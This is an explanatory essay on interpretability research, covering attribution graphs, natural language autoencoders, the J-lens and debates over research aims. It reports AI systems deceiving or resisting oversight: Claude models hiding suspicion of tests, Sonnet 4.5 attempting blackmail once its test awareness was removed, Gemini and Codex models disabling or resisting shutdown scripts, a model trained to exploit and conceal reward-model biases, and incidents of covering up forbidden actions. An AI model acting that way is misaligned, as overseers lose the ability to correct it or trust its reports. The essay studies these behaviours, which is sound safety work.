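Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the inputs did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" left the size estimate mostly intact, but the model answered 98, as if both inputs ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The team warns against reading too much into the exact numbers.

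The same 6-and-9 feature works outside arithmetic. It helped the model predict the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with a 9-and-9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that its own method of adding developed separately during training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if, among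 other things, it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. If the graph is right, the model's report fails the accuracy condition.

The graph could still have missed a carrying step, since it covers only part of the computation. Mueller and colleagues searched a Llama model for one and seemed to find it in the middle layers. But in their test pairs, the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. The search failed completely on random pairs. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats carries as hidden states and interprets a digit that is one too low as a missed carry, so other models or longer sums may involve something closer to the school method.

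The lookup table is in some doubt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as the small networks did for addition modulo 113. Transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. The lookup-table features may be such fragments. However, the model doesn't carry the 1 in either account, so both conflict with its own report.

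Another case depends less on the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got the answer 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. Its written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and the graph showed it working backwards from the suggested answer. When the team changed the suggestion, the reasoning consistently ended at the new number. When the problem instead used a square root that the model could compute, it always reached the right answer, whatever the suggestion.

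### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation.

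Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. For example, when induction heads continue a repeated "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention but not why the heads attended to that mention. When the model correctly chose 1945 as the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph left out the step that identified the correct option. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

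Error terms hide other mechanisms. The model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for a password-stealing program, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to trick a model often use unusual text.

A graph also normally omits inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model confidently invents an answer about a partly familiar name, researchers have to know which inactive features to look for. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

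The most basic problem is that the replacement model can match the real one for the wrong reasons. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A cross-layer feature can also hide steps. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other in turn, while the cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen steps into its first layer.

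Lindsey and colleagues call the method a stepping stone and don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term choice. Hanna and Ameisen mention one possible successor, which is to trace circuits through neurons alone. A 2025 study by Arora and colleagues suggests that researchers can do this, and it would remove the need for a replacement model.

### How far the comparison with biology goes

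The "biology" in the study's title refers to a similarity between training and evolution, both fairly simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms nobody designed. The similarity helps explain why the team describes individual cases before looking for general laws, and why they weren't surprised to find several mechanisms doing one job. The direct and indirect paths from Dallas to Austin form what biologists call a coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in living systems. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that much of biology, including the theory of evolution, began with observing organisms from the outside, and that studies of a model's behaviour can be just as valuable.

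The comparison with biology is weaker for experiments. A biologist can record only a small part of a living brain, may disturb it by recording, and never gets the same animal in exactly the same state twice. Anthropic's researchers can record every activation in Claude and repeat a run with a single number changed. Their transcoders translate numbers they already have, whereas a microscope, which they compare their tools to, reveals things that were too small to see. An error term is a part of the recorded activity that they can't yet interpret.

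Researchers can therefore hold explanations of a network to a stricter standard than biologists usually can. An attribution graph predicts how every feature should affect every later one, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these predictions only coarsely, because their interventions mostly changed whole groups of features. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse. Biologists often study mice because they can't experiment on people, but the team could experiment on Claude itself, and the answer "Sacramento" is convincing because it came from Claude.

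Only people with access to a model's weights can repeat an experiment exactly, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku that means Anthropic and its partners. Findings also carry over less predictably between models than between related species, which inherit many of their mechanisms from common ancestors. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B are similar in size and do the same job, but only one of them moves information about the rhyme to the line break.

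## Reading what Claude represents but does not say

To interpret an attribution graph, researchers have to name and group its features. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation directly into words. The first trains a copy of the model to describe the activation. The second uses a fixed calculation to list the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. With both methods, researchers found signs that Claude models had recognised a safety test without saying so.

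### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the first method to study the rabbit and mouse rhymes, and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method needs two extra copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate *h*′ of the original activation. Training lowers the average of ‖*h* − *h*′‖².

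The team reports the result as a share of variance:

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *h*′‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

where *m* is the average activation. If the two averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the share is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The team therefore first trained it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Opus 4.5 had seen the text but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the other model represented. This stage alone brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4.

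Because nothing in the loss rewards a true description, the two copies could develop a private code that only looks like English. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code so far.

Guessing is harder to rule out. An activation depends on the text that came before it, so the verbalizer can help the reconstructor a lot by describing that text. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it might also recognise an exam question and add that the model suspects a test, even if the activation contains no such suspicion.

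Some details in the verbalizer's descriptions are made up. For the couplet about the carrot, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were right more often than those that didn't. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

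Researchers can check these claims against the text, but not claims about the model's reasoning, so nobody knows how often those are wrong. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* calls some descriptions "plausible" rather than "true". Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoids part of the problem by training a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction. Anyone with the original model can check whether they do by running it on those texts. Feng's examples also recovered unseen activations better than a natural language autoencoder did. However, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

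### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the team changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never any other foreign language. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

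The training data is strong evidence that the descriptions reflected something real, because it exists independently of the tool. The model also seems to have represented the user as a native Russian speaker and acted on that mistake, without any researcher introducing it. This may be an example of Harding's third condition, that a representation can be wrong. But the team counted mentions of a language, and that count can't distinguish a mistaken representation of the user from a plan to answer in Russian. A better test would be to edit only the claim about the user and see whether the model went back to English.

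In another case, the team rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this reading, since features for "ends in 91" were already active on the original problem.

The team also edited descriptions to test whether the model uses the information in them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change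 of the same kind.

This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, where the edited description contained "mouse", the word the model then wrote. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the team apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Signs that the model suspects a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its internal representations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

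To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response. A grader model read the 50 descriptions, and the team counted the transcript as aware if even one of them treated the situation as an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the results:

| Source of transcripts | Share counted as aware |
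|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never stated a suspicion. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it was in a test.

These percentages depend on the rule for combining descriptions. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, independently of the others, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this in ordinary use, but they could be more common in text that resembles an exam. The team uses the measure to compare conditions and does not treat it as the model's own estimate of the probability that it is being tested.

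Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the reading in three ways. The first was the comparison between evaluations and real use. In the second, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. Both checks change the text, so a verbalizer that inferred awareness from the text alone could pass them.

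The third check changed the model's activations instead of its prompts. The team took the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt, then added or subtracted this direction. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. The rise shows only that the verbalizer can detect a signal researchers added, but the fall suggests that the original activations already contained some of that signal, even on evaluations where the model never voiced a suspicion.

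The method also misses obvious cases. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. The randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the stated suspicion didn't mention it. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compared three ways of putting activations into words and found that they disagreed about whether a model was aware it was being tested. Natural language autoencoders sometimes gave no sign of this awareness. A lack of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

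### An auditing game with a known answer

Researchers can score an audit properly if they know what the model is hiding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that an earlier team had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The earlier team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

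An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of this odd behaviour without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a description of it as a known bias of reward models.

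The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the invented study. Its descriptions might have mentioned reward models because of what the verbalizer had already learned, not because the activation encoded them. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret. However, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which matches earlier research that found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. This suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations.

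The advantage also disappeared when the agent could search the documents from the model's initial training, because it found the invented study almost immediately. The descriptions helped the agent identify the common cause, but they didn't help it find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that needs no second language model. A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer affects the later layers, and through them the words that the model is likely to produce now or further on. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one rate of change for each pair of numbers. The team averages it over 1,000 texts:

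*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*), for every *t*′ at or after *t*

Here *l* is the layer, *t* is the position of the small change and *t*′ is a position where it has an effect. To read an activation *h*, the team multiplies it by *J*(*l*) and converts the result into word scores, just as the model does after its last layer.

The averaging matters because the same activation can have very different effects in different texts. Suppose a small change along some direction raises the score for "spider" at rates of 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and changes the score for "the" at rates of 4, −3 and −1. The averages are 2 and 0. The lens therefore links the direction to "spider", which it generally promotes, but not to "the", because its effects on that word vary by text and cancel out.

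The J-lens lists only single tokens, so any made-up story about its output comes from the person reading it. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some later lists make no sense either.

In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the texts contribute very noisy rates of change, which distort the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses a different rule for tracing effects backwards and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the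 original. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The J-lens lists "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's readings along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything orthogonal to those directions unchanged, the model answered 6.

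On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model uses "ant" to work out the number, and that the swap doesn't work only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

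The team defines an activation's J-space component as the part that a few J-lens directions can reproduce. To test whether this component has a special role, they used another method to find directions for the intermediate concepts, then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

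Another experiment separates Harding's first two conditions, that a state carries information and that the network uses it. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so its appearance alone doesn't show that the model is using that representation for a given task.

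### Criticism of the workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The J-space has some similar properties. It typically holds about 25 active word directions at a time, and many different operations can use its contents. Suppressing it badly damaged the model's multi-step reasoning, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions.

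The authors acknowledge important differences. The theory involves signals that circulate in the brain, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, and they haven't found the separate specialised processes that the theory describes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

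The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is also not entirely firm, because Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would be true whatever the experiments found.

Another part of their case is that Sonnet 4.5 can often name a concept that researchers have injected into its J-space. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of similar experiments and called the results "fairly messy". He argues that other factors could explain much of what looks like introspection, though he can't run the same tests on the leading companies' models.

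*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, treats the J-lens and the J-space as separate. That seems right, because the lens could be a good instrument even if the comparison with the brain fails. The spider experiment, for instance, doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

### Removing the suspicion

The strongest evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour comes from a similar blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words like the last two and ran the test 180 times. The model said it was in a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of these runs, compared with none of 180 before the change.

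This experiment meets Harding's second condition better than any of the descriptions of Opus 4.6's suspicions, because the researchers changed the state and the model's decisions changed in the way the reading predicted. The result also makes it unlikely that the suspicion was an artifact of the tool. But the model had usually stated its suspicion, so the experiment is weaker evidence about cases where it doesn't. In the other 167 runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

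Anthropic now reports internal signs of test awareness when it releases a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for such awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge gives a score of 6 or more if the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The score is a judgement that the model used the information, which an intervention would test more directly. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

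## How two laboratories changed what they count as progress

cheema's call to measure effects on behaviour resembles a policy that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had already adopted. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, and seven colleagues announced that their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in the same direction.

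### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to go well. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, so the team picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help, and then a "proxy task", which they can attempt on today's models to check whether they are getting closer. If the North Star is to stop future models behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to remove that behaviour from one current model. They start with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only if those fail.

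The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team concludes that researchers repaired a broken safety test while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model.

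The repair still depended on a claim about what the direction represents. If the direction also encoded something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. The team mentions this possibility and doubts it happened, but ruling it out takes evidence about what the direction encodes.

Another example didn't involve the model's internals. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems, a message warned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the team read the model's reasoning, it seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later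 found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

### Why the team gave up complete reverse engineering

This was partly because models had become more interesting to study. By 2025 they were recognising tests, exploiting flaws in how they were scored and sometimes deceiving people, which earlier models had rarely done. The team was also disappointed by its own and others' progress towards complete explanations. It lists superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders as obstacles. Current models are also harder to explain because they write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which takes far more computation than a single prediction.

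The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. They lowered the error, but they didn't know how low it had to be or what a given improvement would let them do. They learned more from practical comparisons, including disappointing ones with simple probes. They still recommend autoencoders for finding things nobody has thought to look for.

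They also leave room for curiosity, but a researcher should explore for about two weeks and then look for an objective test of whatever turned up. In one project, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the base model it was made from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself. Perhaps the base model could already backtrack, and training had mainly taught it when to do so. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

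This example shows that a proxy task can test an explanation as well as a product. But proxies can mislead, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss all the important lies.

### Anthropic's update

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described Anthropic's change of aim on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from training.

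One reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will increasingly need methods that read internal states, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

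The trend also affects Google DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method and move on if it fails. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to suggest why it resisted shutdown, but if a model reasons without writing, there might be no such clue to read. The advice would still make sense, but researchers would have to move on sooner.

Anthropic's other main reason is that it has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced the decision, and they have to explain what they find to the public. They can't wait for a complete account of the network. These reasons would apply even if work on full decomposition were going well.

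The two teams work somewhat differently. According to the Google DeepMind statement, Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when his team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards believing that it was in real use. Steering along several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone more often. Researchers who had aimed only to stop the mentions might have settled for one of those directions. The Google DeepMind team thinks open-ended exploration suits Lindsey's group partly because it is among the first to examine each new Claude model, and so is likely to find something.

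### The defence of full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares the practical approach to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each value narrows down the problem slightly and can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer the whole state of the program, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. A tool like this for models would be especially useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that behaves well might be doing so only to avoid being caught.

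His other argument is about future models, which may be very different from current ones. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works has no idea when it will break again. By contrast, developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when a new model no longer meets the conditions the method depends on.

Gao also argues that researchers pursuing full understanding can measure their progress. They can test a written explanation by using it to simulate activations, as Tigges and colleagues later did with neurons, and test a circuit by removing the rest of the network. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones for now and should make them stricter as their methods improve. He admits that this creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more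 impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

His main evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. The researchers train these models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then remove as much of the model as they can while keeping its performance on one task. For example, a model that writes Python code has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

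Gao compares such circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing between two names. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the feedforward layers unexplained. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test was also somewhat stricter, because OpenAI replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the full range of training text. Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences, which carry much more information about the task.

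The comparison favours the sparse models because OpenAI built them to be easy to interpret, whereas Wang and colleagues studied an existing model. Gao accepts that this makes the two harder to compare. He also says that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are usually much less clear than those in the published circuits, and that the method can't be scaled up to the most capable models. He hopes instead that researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable model as good as GPT-1.

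### Hidden structure and hidden thoughts

One reader of Gao's essay objected that nobody could hold a complete explanation of a large model in their head. Gao's side might reply that a person only has to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be sure of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, and self-repair makes that very difficult. The reader asked how settling for an answer that is only well supported would differ from the pragmatic approach.

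Another reader answered part of this objection. Suppose developers detect bad behaviour with a probe and train the model until the probe stops firing. The model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to represent the same plan in a form the probe misses. Developers who understood where the plan came from could try to correct the cause. They wouldn't need to understand the whole model to do this, only the right part of it.

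Google DeepMind had listed superposition first among its reasons for thinking that reverse engineering was out of reach. In an essay published ten months later, Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable as they are. If he is right, researchers can study the network directly and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations. Superposition would no longer be an obstacle, and the errors of sparse autoencoders would matter much less. Self-repair and long series of tool calls would remain obstacles.

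The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Jacob Hilton, however, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

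### How long to wait

In the summary by Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Nanda's team put it more mildly, saying that the ambitious goals might still work with more time and investment, and that complete reverse engineering should remain one bet among several.

Potts finds the change of aim hard to judge. Completely reverse-engineering a large language model is an extremely ambitious goal, and he estimates that the team gave it only about four years. He would not be surprised if it took 40, or even 400. But he agrees that people motivated by safety do better to look for smaller successes. He regrets that the announcement made many people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole.

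Potts and the Google DeepMind team could both be right, because the goal might be achievable in 40 years but still far too late to help with the first dangerous systems. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. It adds that short feedback loops would help even if AGI were 20 years away, because long projects usually advance through smaller steps that can be checked.

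Defenders of basic science dispute this last claim. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that demanding a practical rationale steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all before they had thought of them. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the risk should generally prefer them.

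Famous breakthroughs are weak evidence about how to run a research team, because failed projects with similar motives are mostly forgotten. The Google DeepMind team accepts that curiosity may produce the biggest discoveries, but its argument is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. The team thinks basic science already attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it, though it admits that this is hard to measure.

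Knowledge about networks has also proved useful in ways its discoverers may not have planned. Potts gives several examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, helped researchers improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. These applications took far less than 40 years, but they came from understanding particular mechanisms rather than whole networks. They therefore support the case for basic research more than the case for complete reverse engineering.

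### Laws of training and patterns across the network

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is beginning to emerge. They compare mechanistic interpretability to the biology of neural networks and say learning mechanics should become the physics. They expect the two fields to support each other.

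Simon and colleagues want to predict overall quantities, such as how a network's error falls as it gets larger or sees more data, without working out what each neuron does, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They point to simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and to rules that let engineers choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training, makes numerical predictions and has clearly stated limits. They don't think it should describe everything, because a fully detailed description would be as large as the thing it describes.

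Such a theory could help with a recurring problem in studies of circuits. Researchers can describe the circles that a small network uses for modular addition, but they have had trouble explaining why training produces them. A law of training might let them predict which structures will form. It would be less help in explaining a single incident, just as an investigator who knows the laws of physics still has to find out which bolt failed. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine as a precedent, because engineers built it before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. The example supports their claim that theory can follow practice, but it also means that people had to run the engines without the theory.

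Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted mechanistic interpretability for years. In the discussion under the same statement, he thanked Nanda for changing course openly and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He thinks researchers should treat networks as complex systems, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking molecules. He would rather study patterns spread across a whole network than build up an explanation from neurons and circuits.

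The Sonnet 4.5 example supports him to some extent. Lindsey's team changed the model's behaviour with one direction spread across many activations, without needing to know what any neuron did. But such a pattern can combine several things that usually occur together, and checking whether it does may require looking at the parts. Meteorologists also use physical laws to identify which large-scale quantities matter. Nobody has an equally good list of such quantities for language models, which is a reason to want the theory Simon and colleagues hope for.

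### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Most of this argument concerns safety, but interpretability might also teach people about the subject a network has mastered. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so it may use ideas that human players don't have.

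The team looked for these ideas as directions in AlphaZero's activations. They compared the states along a line of play that AlphaZero chose with the states along a line that it had considered and judged worse. If *z*⁺ is a state on the chosen line and *z*⁻ the matching state on the rejected one, they wanted a direction *v* with few non-zero entries for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

A direction that meets this condition might still be useless or already familiar, so the team tried to teach each candidate idea to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the idea. They kept an idea only if the weaker version then played more like the full program on other positions of the same type. They also discarded ideas that they could reconstruct about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

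Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining ideas, at first without help. Next they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played and the lines it had calculated. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the final puzzles than in the first ones, though some improved much more than others.

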